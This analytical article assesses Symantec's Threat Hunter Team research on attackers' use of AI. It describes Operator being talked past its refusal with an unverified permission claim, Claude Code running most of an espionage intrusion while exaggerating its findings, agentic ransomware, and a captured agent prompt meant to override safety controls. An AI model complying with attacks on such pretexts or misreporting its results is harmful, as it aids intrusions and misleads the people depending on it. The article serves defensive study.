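# Symantec's Threat Hunter Team and its research on attackers' use of AI

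## The Threat Hunter Team and its blog

The Threat Hunter Team is a group of security researchers at Broadcom, an American maker of computer chips and business software. They investigate break-ins at organisations that run Broadcom's Symantec and Carbon Black security products, and publish some of their findings on the company's blog, security.com. They have traditionally written about espionage groups and criminal gangs, and since 2024 they have also covered attackers' use of AI.

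Symantec's *Meet the Threat Hunters Who Alert Security Teams To What’s Coming* traces the team to 2011, when Symantec, then an independent company, set up an Attack Investigation Team. A year earlier, Symantec had found that someone was using Stuxnet, malware that could disrupt industrial control systems, against Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. The new team's job was to track every known espionage group and every major cybercrime organisation. It found enough that Symantec added writers and software developers, and by 2020 it had become the Threat Hunters. Its better-known finds include Regin, stealthy malware it exposed in 2014, and Daxin, a tool used by China-backed attackers that it exposed in 2022.

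The group now has three parts. Investigators and malware analysts work on incidents in customers' networks, data scientists use the results to train Broadcom's software to recognise similar attacks, and writers turn the investigations into reports. In 2022, Symantec described this as a loop, since the software's alerts give the investigators new leads.

### Owners, names and addresses

Broadcom completed its purchase of Symantec's Enterprise Security business on 4 November 2019 (Broadcom, 2019). The price was $10.7 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *Broadcom Merges Symantec and Carbon Black Into New Business Unit*.

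According to Symantec's *Some Legends Are True*, a group of hackers from the US National Security Agency founded Carbon Black in 2011 to record everything that happens on an organisation's computers and store it centrally. The software company VMware bought Carbon Black in 2019, and Broadcom bought VMware in 2023. Broadcom first planned to spin off Carbon Black but decided against it. In March 2024 it merged the business with Symantec to form an Enterprise Security Group, according to Security Boulevard's *Broadcom Merging Carbon Black, Symantec to Create Security Unit* (2024).

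Many recent publications use the longer name "the Symantec and Carbon Black Threat Hunter Team" because of the merger of Symantec and Carbon Black. The merger also gave the researchers Carbon Black's telemetry, the records of activity that security software collects from customers' computers. In March 2026 Broadcom announced Symantec CBX, which combines the two brands' technology in one product.

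The blog has moved too. In late July 2024, Symantec was still publishing it at symantec-enterprise-blogs.security.com. By the summer of 2025, when Symantec's *Say Hello to the New SECURITY.COM* announced a redesign, the team's posts were appearing on the main security.com site. The exact date of the move is unclear, but older posts were moved as well.

### What the team publishes

Anyone can read the blog, and the redesigned site is for security and IT professionals, whatever products they use. Paying customers also get a daily email on security news, short alerts about urgent threats, and data feeds. The team's white papers are longer studies of a single theme.

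In Symantec's *Cyber Legends* interview, Brigid O Gorman, an analyst on the team, explained how the team chooses its subjects. Often a researcher notices something suspicious during an investigation and thinks customers or the public should know about it. White papers tend to start from a broad theme, such as AI or ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The team publishes material if it thinks readers will find it useful. That is sensible for a blog, but it means the published cases are not a representative sample of attacks, so they are not reliable evidence of trends.

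Symantec's July 2024 post *Growing Number of Threats Leveraging AI* follows the blog's usual form. It begins with the finding that attackers appeared to be writing code with large language models (LLMs). These are AI systems that learn from text and produce text or code in reply to a request. The post then goes through two example attacks step by step, with screenshots. Both start with phishing, sending deceptive messages to make someone reveal information or run harmful code. One continues with a script in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering Windows computers, which attackers often misuse. After a short conclusion, the post refers readers to Symantec's protection bulletins and assures them that its products will block the malicious files the company has obtained.

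The post ends with about three dozen file fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a string of characters computed from a file's contents. The list is the part of a post that outsiders can most easily use. Defenders can search their own machines for matches, and other firms that hold the same files can examine them for themselves. But changing a single character in a script changes its fingerprint, so the list catches only exact copies of these files and will miss the next version an attacker asks an LLM to write.

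The posts have since grown longer and more explicit about uncertainty. The 2024 post was a three-minute read and expressed uncertainty through words like "likely" and "suspected". Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, from 12 November 2026, is a twenty-minute read that opens with seven key findings. It also gives confidence levels for its main conclusions, with high confidence that the attackers had help from AI and moderate confidence that a person was relaying text between the AI and the victim's server.

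### Four kinds of evidence

The team's work on AI rests on four kinds of evidence, which answer different questions.

A staged test shows what is possible. Early in 2025 the researchers had Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, mount a small attack on one of their own colleagues. An AI agent is an LLM with tools, such as a web browser, that let it carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In such a test the researchers choose the target, the accounts and the wording of the request, and they can watch the whole attack, which is rarely possible with a real one. But they can't learn from a success whether any criminal does the same thing, or from one demonstration how often the attack would work. The results also go out of date quickly, because they apply only to the version of the product tested.

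Script analysis gives indirect evidence of what real attackers do. The researchers take code from an attack and look for habits typical of LLMs, such as a tidy, grammatically perfect comment above every function. In 2024 they also got ChatGPT to produce similar code from simple prompts, which shows only that an LLM could have written the attackers' script. Proofpoint, another security firm, found similar comments in a script in April 2024. Broadcom's *Arms Race*, the team's November 2025 white paper, quotes Proofpoint as saying that the attacker might have written the script with an LLM, rewritten it with one, or copied it from someone else who had used one. An attacker can also remove much of the evidence by deleting the comments, so some LLM-written code will pass as human work, and there is no good way to know how much.

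Telemetry lets the researchers see which commands ran on customers' machines, where, and when. It is the best of the four for establishing that an attack took place and how it unfolded. It is less useful for counting attacks, because the records cover only organisations that run the software. A rise in recorded AI-assisted attacks could mean more such attacks, more customers, or researchers who have got better at recognising the signs.

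Telemetry from a victim's computer does not include the attacker's screen, so the researchers have to infer the use of AI from the style and timing of the commands. In the retailer case they could not identify the model. They also have to infer how much the AI was doing. In an AI-assisted attack, a person directs the work and an AI supplies text, code or advice. In an autonomous attack, an agent chooses and carries out successive steps without a person approving each one. The same commands might appear in the log either way, which is partly why the team was less confident about the human go-between than about the AI. Outsiders have even less evidence, since they see only the extracts the team publishes.

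A honeypot is a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers and record what they send. The team's honeypot is set up to look like an unprotected AI service on the open internet. By October 2026 it had recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). It can capture the instructions an attacker gives to an AI, so researchers have less need to guess from style. The decoy did not run the attackers' tools, so the researchers learned what the attackers sent and what they meant it to do, but not whether it would have worked against a real target. One operator can send thousands of requests from many addresses, so the 127,000 is not a count of attacks.

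### The team's position in *Arms Race*

The white paper *Arms Race* is the closest the team has come to a general statement on AI. It treats phishing as the clearest gain for attackers so far. Many ransomware groups work from Russia and Eastern Europe but write to victims in English, and LLMs fix the clumsy English that has often given them away. The paper sees less benefit for malware, where it finds that attackers have used AI "with varying degrees of success". It regards LLMs on their own as passive because the attacker still has to act on their output, whereas agents can take those actions themselves.

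According to the opening summary of the blog post that launched Symantec's paper *Arms Race*, agents are more likely to affect the quantity of attacks than their quality. Neither text lays out the full argument, but together they contain its parts. Easy translation and ready-made phishing kits with AI features let less skilled people carry out attacks, and working faster lets each of them target more victims. The malicious tasks that Operator could perform were simple compared with the work of a skilled attacker.

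The same launch post also describes AI-assisted attacks as becoming "increasingly sophisticated and widespread", which does not fit easily with that forecast. The team may mean that weak attackers will rise to the level of average ones while the best stay where they are, but the post doesn't say so. The team's findings from the autumn of 2026 fit the forecast reasonably well. In both the retailer intrusion and the honeypot case, the researchers saw no new techniques, only familiar ones that AI made faster or easier to use.

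Other parts of the paper are now out of date. According to the launch post, LLMs were not yet good enough to develop malware without humans. One of the main pieces of evidence was a March 2025 experiment in which Tenable, a security company, got the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to write a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) but had to fix serious errors by hand. Models have improved greatly since then. The white paper also described a scenario in which an attacker tells an agent to "breach Acme Corp." and leaves it to work out the steps. Less than a year later, the honeypot captured instructions for roughly that kind of agent.

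Much of the evidence in *Arms Race* comes from other organisations. The team contributes its 2024 scripts, the Operator test and some prompts that got ChatGPT and Gemini to write phishing-style emails. For most of the rest, it relies on OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and several security firms. The paper is a useful survey, but some of its cases are much stronger evidence than others. In a 2021 experiment, Singapore's Government Technology Agency sent phishing emails to 200 of its own staff, who clicked more often on the AI-written ones. By contrast, the paper describes the abilities of Xanthorox, an AI system for criminals, largely in its seller's words. Two of the reports of LLM-written PowerShell may also cover the same activity, since Broadcom acknowledges that the campaign Proofpoint described may have been part of what Symantec's researchers reported.

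Pages 9 to 11 of the 12-page paper describe nine Broadcom technologies, from an early virus detector called Bloodhound to AI-written incident summaries. Even the passage on Xanthorox ends by recommending "the best and most up-to-date security software". Broadcom sells protection against the threat its researchers describe, so a more alarming threat is good for sales. This doesn't make the research wrong, but claims about attackers and claims about products need separate checking. The paper gives much less evidence for the product claims.

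### "Up to 100% confidence"

On 15 April 2025, Broadcom launched Incident Prediction, a feature designed to predict an attacker's next move, much as an LLM predicts the next word in a sentence. Broadcom (2025) says that LLMs inspired the feature and that it was trained on more than 500,000 attack chains, which are sequences of steps from real attacks that the Threat Hunter Team had catalogued.

In Broadcom's example, an attacker downloads and runs a script that uses PowerShell to fetch a ZIP file and unpack it into a public folder. The software raises an alert and shows the analyst the likely next steps, each with its probability as a percentage. The most likely is that PowerShell will run another script and try to steal passwords. The analyst chooses which steps to block, while the rest of the network keeps working, and can undo the blocks later.

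The design is sensible because attackers do repeat themselves, but the advertised performance is questionable. The launch post, Symantec's *Using AI to Predict, Stop and Recover from the Next Ransomware Incident*, promised that the feature could predict the next four or five moves "with up to 100% confidence". The white paper, the team's history and a later marketing post, Symantec's *You Deserve Every Advantage*, all repeat the phrase.

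"Up to" gives only a maximum, and no probability can exceed 100%. The phrase would be true if the system made 1,000 predictions, ten at 100% and the other 990 at 20%. It would also be true if nearly all the predictions were wrong, as long as some were made at 100%.

The confidence percentage on the analyst's screen is the system's own estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. Testing that estimate requires comparing predictions with what attackers went on to do, to see whether about 90% of the moves rated at 90% happened. Broadcom's public descriptions of the feature include no such comparison. They also don't specify whether the percentage applies to each move or to the whole sequence of four or five. The difference is large, because if each of five predicted moves had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting all five right would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

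According to the launch post, the system made "high-confidence predictions" in 80% of incidents in real deployments. This figure measures how often the system was confident, but it doesn't indicate what level of confidence counted as "high" or how often those predictions came true. Accuracy is hard to measure in live use because once an analyst blocks a predicted move, nobody can see whether the attacker would have made it. Broadcom could test the system more fairly by running it on past attacks kept out of the training data, then publishing the hit rate at each level of confidence and the share of false alarms.

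The April 2025 press release was more restrained than the blog. In it, Eric Chien, a senior member of the Threat Hunter Team, spoke of the next four or five "possible moves" and gave no percentage. The question of accuracy was still open in November 2026, when the training organisation SANS advertised *How Predictive AI Is Rewriting the Attacker Timeline* (2026), a sponsored webcast with a Broadcom speaker. Its instructor was to raise hard questions, including where false positives arise and "how accuracy ratings are derived".

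## The 2025 test of OpenAI's Operator

OpenAI released Operator as a research preview on 23 January 2025. Within seven weeks, the Threat Hunter Team had used it to send a phishing email to a colleague. The team described the test in a Symantec blog post, *AI: Advent of Agents Opens New Possibilities for Attackers*. SC Media's *OpenAI's Operator AI agent can be used in phishing attacks, say researchers* dates the post to 13 March 2025, and Grant (2025) discussed the test the same day in *How AI Agents Can Perform Autonomous Phishing Attacks*.

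The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could carry out an attack from start to finish with little human help. A year earlier, they had told organisations that LLMs were "largely passive" and predicted that developers would add agents to them. With Operator, they could see what difference adding an agent made.

The team gave Operator four tasks. It had to identify who held a particular role at the company, find that person's email address, write a PowerShell script to gather information about a computer, and email the script with a convincing lure. The target was Dick O'Brien, a member of the team.

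### What Operator did

Operator refused the first request on the grounds that the job involved "sending unsolicited emails and potentially sensitive information", which might break privacy and security policies. The researchers reworded the request to include a claim of permission, and Operator went ahead without verifying the claim.

Operator found O'Brien's name easily because it appears, along with O'Brien's job title, on Symantec's site and in the press. The email address took longer because it isn't public, so Operator deduced it from other Broadcom addresses. This was a modest inference, since companies usually build their addresses to a fixed pattern, but a simple automated script would probably have stopped when it couldn't find the address.

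Before writing the PowerShell script, Operator opened several web pages about the language, apparently for guidance. It also found and installed a text-editor add-on for Google Drive to write in. Then it drafted an email urging O'Brien to run the script and sent it under the fictitious name Eric Hogan. It used a Google account that the researchers had created for the test, with the display name "IT Support". Symantec called the email "reasonably convincing".

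It is unclear how much help Operator had. The March post mentions the reworded request and "minimal guidance" about the email. In the November 2025 post that launched *Arms Race*, Broadcom wrote that Operator had needed "a small amount of tweaking and guidance" and had then worked "relatively autonomously". Neither post records when a person stepped in, although the test was meant to find out how little human help an agent would need.

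### How much one success can show

The researchers asked whether an agent *could* do this, and one success is enough to show that it can. But they reported no repeated trials, so the success rate is unknown. If Operator completed all four tasks only 5% of the time, a team that tried ten times would still have about a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The target was also easy to find. An accounts clerk who had never appeared in the press would have been harder to find, and perhaps a more likely victim. The researchers also did part of the attacker's work by setting up an account with a plausible sender name.

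The team also did not compare Operator with a person. Someone with a little experience could do all four tasks by hand, so measuring the time or money the agent saved would have been useful. The Singapore experiment that the team later cited in *Arms Race* included such a comparison.

But the biggest gap is between sending an email and breaching a network. The message has to get past the company's mail filter, the recipient has to believe it and run the script, and the computer's security software has to let the script work. Symantec reported on none of these steps. The four tasks also did not include getting the script's information back to the attacker, and that information, a description of one computer, is at most preparation for a break-in. Operator composed and sent a phishing email with very little help, but an "end-to-end" attack would also include the steps after the email is sent.

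### OpenAI's response

TechRadar's *AI agents can be hijacked to write and send phishing attacks* includes a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who pointed to usage policies that forbid fraud and deception, "proactive safety mitigations" and strict rate limits, and said OpenAI was still refining Operator. Rate limits make it slower to send phishing emails in bulk from one account, but the statement did not mention any change in how Operator handled claims of permission.

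That would be hard to fix. Companies hire testers to send phishing emails to their staff, and Symantec's own test was a similar exercise. An agent that refused every such request would be useless to these testers, but one that takes the user's word will also help anyone willing to lie. Asking for proof would be a compromise, and the researchers noted that Operator didn't ask for any.

OpenAI's later work on agent security aimed to protect users from outsiders, whereas in Symantec's test the user was the attacker. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was trying to protect the agent in its Atlas browser from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of another person's agent. OpenAI was investing in automated red teaming (using software to attack its own product and find weaknesses) and in faster fixes, though it thought prompt injection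 was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

### The "breach Acme Corp" forecast

Symantec described the technology behind Operator as "still in its infancy" and its malicious uses as fairly simple. But the researchers expected rapid progress, and they imagined an attacker telling an agent to "breach Acme Corp" and leaving it to choose and carry out the steps. The agent might write and compile programs, set up command-and-control infrastructure (the servers from which an attacker directs infected machines) and keep its access to the network for several days. This would "massively reduce the barriers to entry for attackers".

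Eight months later, Broadcom's *Arms Race* repeated the caveat and the forecast almost word for word and reported no new test. The launch post is slightly misleading on this point because it describes a project using "ChatGPT Agent (formerly Operator)", which could make readers think the team had tested the newer product.

By November 2025 the forecast was also behind events, because a campaign much like the one the team had imagined had already taken place.

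### Two attacks run largely by agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed intrusions. The attackers had built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. They also posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Symantec had found much the same weakness in Operator.

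Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions, such as the move from scanning to active exploitation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and exploiting it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. At its peak, the system made several requests per second, too fast for anyone to have approved each step.

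Claude also exaggerated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, by the market research firm Forrester, concluded that the attack "wasn't quite autonomous nor fully agentic" because people still gave direction at critical points. That is a strict standard, since Claude worked through long stretches of the campaign without anyone approving each step.

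The other case is a ransomware attack from late June 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report for the cloud security company Sysdig, called it the first documented case of a complete extortion operation driven by an LLM. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the attacker. The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched that machine for passwords and keys. It then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

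Clark's best evidence that an agent was in charge is how it handled failure. When it created an administrator account and could not log in, it issued new code within 31 seconds that addressed the likely cause, and the next login worked. The code also contained plain-English comments explaining the purpose of each step, but these are weaker evidence because they suggest only that an LLM wrote the code. The quick, specific corrections suggest that it was also reading the results.

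Clark could not see the agent's instructions and does not know where it got the password for the database server. Some details, such as text planted for the agent to read, suggest that the Langflow machine was a decoy, though Clark does not call it one. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim.

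In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes a similar objection from Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel. Walton complained that many second-hand reports overlooked the person directing the LLM, who appeared to be unskilled.

### How the forecast has held up

Both cases come close to the forecast's central claim, that an attacker would name a target and an agent would do the rest. Walton is right to object to talk of AI attacking people by itself, but this does not count against the forecast, in which the attacker also picks the victim and gives the order ("breach Acme Corp"). The Chinese campaign does not fully match the forecast because people had to approve each new phase. Clark describes no such approvals in the JadePuffer attack, but without the agent's instructions it is impossible to tell how much of the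 plan a person had written in advance.

Neither case shows that an agent can break into any company an attacker chooses. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions among about 30 targets. JadePuffer's victim had left a database server exposed to the internet, as well as software with weaknesses that had been publicly known for years.

The prediction about lasting access has been fairly accurate. Claude kept track of its work over several days and, in one of Anthropic's examples, created a backdoor account in a victim's database. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had handed lasting access to other teams. JadePuffer's agent set the Langflow machine to contact the attacker's server every 30 minutes, a basic way to keep access.

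The idea that agents would build their own infrastructure and malware has less support. A person supplied JadePuffer's servers. The Chinese group built the framework around Claude and relied mostly on open-source security tools. The agents wrote plenty of code, but neither account describes them compiling new malware. The team may have overestimated how much new malware such an attack would need.

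The Chinese campaign is poor evidence that AI lowers barriers to entry, because the group behind it was well resourced and professionally organised. JadePuffer is better evidence if Walton is right that its operator lacked skill. But the attack was botched as extortion, because the agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it. The victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

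Walton also says that the operator failed to provide a Bitcoin address. Clark is less sure. The address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which an LLM might have reproduced from its training data, but it is also a live wallet with 737 transactions. In either case, AI seems to have made it easier to destroy a company's database than to profit from extortion.

By the autumn of 2026, these were no longer isolated cases. According to CyberInsider, Google's third-quarter report described a financially motivated attacker who used a group of agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, described attackers increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. Eight days later, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel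 and Fakterman, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reported similar campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across several platforms with standard tools.

These reports support the central idea of agents carrying out intrusions. The use of standard tools also fits the team's view that agents would affect the number of attacks more than their quality. The size of the trend is harder to judge because "increasingly" gives no figure and both companies sell defences. On the same day as its threat report, Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Gemini-based security product.

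The barriers may also be falling because attackers can now use agent frameworks that other people have built. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026) advises defenders on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks built for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems to find their weaknesses. The Chinese group had to build its own framework a year earlier.

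## Evidence of AI use in real attacks

The Threat Hunter Team has to infer how real attackers use AI from what the attackers leave behind. Its first attempt, in 2024, relied almost entirely on the style of this material. Its later evidence is better, but its claim about the number of AI-assisted attacks is still hard to check.

### The 2024 scripts

Symantec's July 2024 post described two attacks in detail. In one, victims received an email about an urgent financing matter with a password-protected ZIP file. Opening the shortcut inside started a PowerShell script, which led to malware such as Rhadamanthys, which steals information. In the other, an email disguised as a human resources notice carried a web page whose code downloaded more malware.

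The researchers attributed the PowerShell script to an LLM because of its neat layout and grammatically correct comments. They also attributed the web page to an LLM, citing "characteristic features" that they showed in a screenshot but did not list.

ChatGPT's similar output confirmed that LLM-written scripts can look like this, but the strength of the evidence also depends on how often human-written scripts do. Suppose LLMs wrote one in ten malicious scripts, and 80% of those have tidy comments. If 10% of human-written scripts have them too, a script with tidy comments has only about a 47% chance of being an LLM's work. If the human figure is 1%, the chance rises to about 90%. The post doesn't include the human figure, which the team could have estimated from malicious scripts collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A long-established antivirus company presumably has many of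 these.

People also have ordinary reasons to write tidy scripts. Programming courses teach students to comment their code, attackers copy from tutorials, and LLMs learned the style from people. Good grammar is also weak evidence of AI use. Broadcom noted in *Arms Race* that clumsy English can give a foreign attacker away, but the good English cited in the 2024 argument could also come from a native speaker or anyone with decent translation software.

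Some of the team's claims went further than its evidence. The researchers called the PowerShell script "likely" LLM-generated in the text but left out "likely" in the caption. In the conclusion, they wrote that they had shown AI helping attackers to craft convincing phishing emails, but they had described the human resources email as "human-crafted" and offered no evidence that AI wrote the other email.

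Researchers still infer AI use from the style of code, sometimes with stronger evidence. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) covers a PowerShell script that the security company Huntress recovered from an incident in June 2026. The script had a placeholder where a real server name should have been, and several fallback methods for the same job. The script's title included the words "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests a long exchange with a chatbot about code that kept failing. That is harder to explain as one programmer's neat habits, though the attacker could have copied the finished script from somebody else.

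### The retailer intrusion

In September 2026, attackers broke into a US retailer and were active on its web server and at least six other machines. Symantec's first piece of evidence that they used AI is a sudden change in the commands they sent to the web server.

On 22 September the commands looked as if a person had typed them. The attackers carried out 110 actions, with commands averaging about 45 characters, and made three typing errors, each corrected within seconds. They also ran the same blocked piece of malware five times in about 20 minutes without changing their approach. The next day they sent around 50 scripts in roughly two hours. The median script was more than 500 characters long, and none contained a typing error. Each script combined several checks, labelled the results and limited the amount of output.

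The first day's commands total about 4,950 characters (110 × 45) and contain three errors, or one per 1,650 characters. Someone typing the second day's roughly 25,000 characters (50 × 500) with the same accuracy would have made about 15 errors. Three errors are not much to estimate a rate from, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. If the error rate had been the same on both days, the chance of all three errors falling on the first day, which had about a sixth of the text, would be roughly 1 in 220.

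The speed also makes hand typing less likely. Someone typing 25,000 characters in two hours would have to average about 208 characters, or some 40 words, a minute without stopping to read the results.

So the attackers almost certainly did not type these scripts into the server, but they could have pasted in code that a person had written earlier. Experienced attackers keep collections of tested scripts, in which any typing errors would already have been corrected. The scripts' length, labels and careful error handling would also fit this explanation.

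The comments are much harder to explain this way. Several scripts opened with comments that stated a hypothesis, cited earlier results and revised a previous conclusion. According to one, earlier negative results about a server had come through an unreliable connection, so the attackers needed to test again from a machine with a direct route. A saved script would not contain remarks about results from this network. A person could have written them during the attack, but would have had little reason to explain their thinking in a command that would run once. LLMs often put such explanations in their code. The team has high confidence that the attackers used AI, and the comments justify that confidence far better than the typing does.

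### A person between the AI and the server

The attackers used a web shell, a page planted on a compromised web server that let them run commands on the server. The team concluded, with moderate confidence, that a person was copying the server's output into an AI tool and pasting the next script back into the web shell.

The researchers based this conclusion on the gaps between scripts. No gap was shorter than seven seconds, and pauses of two to eight minutes came before changes of strategy. They saw no rapid bursts like those scanning software produces, and no contact at fixed intervals, which would have suggested an automatic process.

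These timings are consistent with a person copying and pasting, but an agent could also have produced them. JadePuffer's agent, for instance, took 31 seconds to correct its failed login. A model that reasons for longer about harder decisions would also pause before changing strategy, and an agent that had to wait for a person to approve each command would leave similar gaps. The short, labelled output is also inconclusive, since it would suit both copying by hand and any model that can take in only a limited amount of text.

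Researchers who control the server can run a better test. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Palisade Research combined timing with prompt injection, which might sway an LLM but probably not a person. Its decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts in about three months and flagged eight as potential AI agents. Symantec was studying a real victim's server after the attack and had no such test. Dekel and Fakterman report that the autonomous agents in their cases left distinct operational traces, so investigators may eventually have evidence besides timing.

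Even if the team is right about the copying and pasting, it is unclear whether the person chose each move and asked the AI only for code, or pasted in whatever it suggested. The AI probably did much of the planning, since the comments show evidence being weighed and conclusions being revised.

### Did AI "revive" the attack?

The title of the team's post, *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, implies that the attackers recovered because of AI. On 22 September, security software stopped every piece of malware they tried to run. The next day, they were running commands on a second server about 10 minutes after first querying SolarWinds Orion, the retailer's monitoring software. In that time they identified an unfamiliar component that passes messages between programs, took the secret key protecting it and used the key to reach the second server.

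That speed is the best evidence that AI helped. But similar labelled scripts had already appeared on three database servers in the same network on 18 September, three days before activity began on the web server. So the attackers had probably used AI before the hand-typed phase, and they already had access to other machines. Their work on the web server had stalled, but the intrusion as a whole may not have. The team reports the earlier scripts, but the introduction to its report still says the attackers "began using an AI" overnight.

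The return to typing commands by hand may mean that two people shared the work and only one of them used AI. The comments disappeared from the data between 19 and 22 September and came back in a different style. The team thinks this may indicate a second AI model, but it could also indicate a second person. If a more skilled colleague took over on 23 September, that person deserves some of the credit.

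The attackers also stopped trying to load malware that the security software recognised and instead used scripts and software already present in the network. A competent person could have made the same switch, since none of the techniques was new.

The team may have the material for a better comparison. It found overlapping files and infrastructure in two other intrusions, one in August and one at a securities firm in July, and saw no signs of AI in either. If those attackers met similar obstacles, the time they took to get past them would give some idea of what AI added. The comparison would be rough, because they may have used AI without leaving a trace.

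The attackers later stole domain credentials, which control access across a company's network. They could have been preparing for a ransomware attack, but the team observed no data theft or encryption.

### "Dozens" of attacks since May

The retailer case was "one of dozens" of AI-assisted attacks that Symantec had investigated since May 2026. Most of the activity took place in September, so the team concluded that the pace had "picked up sharply".

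The team didn't give an exact total or explain how it counted, so "dozens" could mean 30 attacks or 90. It also didn't say whether it required comments like those in the retailer's logs or accepted a tidy script as enough evidence, or whether it counted one gang attacking ten companies once or ten times. Without the total number of intrusions Symantec investigated in the same months, readers can't tell whether the share involving AI rose.

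If the total was 36, at least 19 of the attacks took place in September, leaving at most 17 for the other five months or so, including all of October. The apparent drop after September's rise is more likely to reflect October investigations that were unfinished when the post appeared on 12 November than a real fall in attacks, since the retailer case took seven weeks to reach publication. If so, the monthly figures partly reflect how quickly the team works.

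Symantec's "AI-assisted" could cover anything from one borrowed script to two hours of continuous advice, and a published set of categories would make the term clearer. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) separates three kinds of attack: those in which a person uses AI to produce something, such as a script; those in which malware queries a model while running; and those in which a person sets the goal and AI carries out the intrusion. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to sort cases that Anthropic had investigated.

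The true number could also be much higher than the team's. Sophos has more than 625,000 customer organisations and still finds it difficult to prove AI use, because AI help is often invisible in telemetry. It thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can directly show. Sophos has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but one of its cases supports it.

In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to develop malware and test it against security products, including Sophos's own. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. Sophos knew about the agents only because the attacker had left the whole development setup on a device that Sophos could examine. It found no sign of AI inside the malware that the attacker deployed, so a later victim's logs might have contained no evidence of how the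 attacker had made it.

The team may also have mistakenly counted some human work that looks like an LLM's. Nobody has measured either error well enough to correct a figure like "dozens".

### Prompt logs

The best way to avoid guessing at AI use from style is to find the attacker's conversation with the AI. Programming tools such as Claude Code and Gemini keep a history on the user's computer, and the security company Red Canary has published examples that show the prompts and when the user entered them. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed a large collection of such logs from attackers' machines for Talos, Cisco's threat research group.

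The logs record the attackers' requests and the models' responses. Attackers usually got past a model's safeguards simply by claiming that they had permission, as Symantec's researchers had done with Operator. The results still depended on the attacker's skill. Novices could produce working malicious tools but struggled to improve them, while experts got sophisticated results.

With a log of this kind from the retailer's attackers, researchers could probably have identified the model and seen how much of the plan came from a person. They might also have been able to explain the scripts of 18 September.

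Prompt logs also give a skewed sample of attackers. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos obtained them because the attackers had accidentally exposed them online, so careful attackers are probably missing. Researchers also need evidence from the targets to confirm that an attack succeeded, and Talos had such evidence in at least one case. A French-speaking attacker used an AI-assisted system to scan 9,180 machines and collected passwords and source code from 54 of them, or about 0.6%.

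### The honeypot capture

The team also saw an attacker's instructions through Symantec's honeypot, which received the complete set for an attack agent in the summer of 2026. Researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar described them in a report on 21 October.

The decoy captured so much because the program that runs an agent's tools has to send the model its instructions, a list of tools and the results so far before the model can reply with the next step. If the model is on someone else's server, that server's owner can read all of this. The operators of this agent mistook Symantec's decoy for a working model and sent it their whole plan.

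They were attempting LLMjacking, the use of someone else's AI model without permission. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the attackers either use up processing time on the owner's hardware or leave the owner to pay a commercial provider's fees. The attackers also stay anonymous and avoid provider bans on their own accounts. Their targets include model servers left open by default and company gateways to paid AI accounts. Most of these services accept requests in the same format, so one scanner can find them.

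Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims losing hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warns that a business can run up $100,000 in minutes. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, though many of them probably run models too small to plan a long attack.

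The captured agent was also designed to harm a second group of victims. Under its instructions, the model would search the internet for vulnerable systems, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request described about 74 tools for doing this. Other instructions were meant to override commercial models' safety controls by presenting password theft as ordinary development work.

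These figures describe the agent's design, and a description of what a tool is for doesn't prove that the tool works. The 100,000 steps are an upper limit. At ten seconds a step, the agent would need more than 11 days to reach it, and the owner of the hijacked model might well notice the bill before then. Since the decoy did not run the tools, the capture is not evidence that the operators broke into anything.

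The same goes for a request that arrived from another address the next day. It contained a hidden script for installing mining software, apparently written for camera servers.

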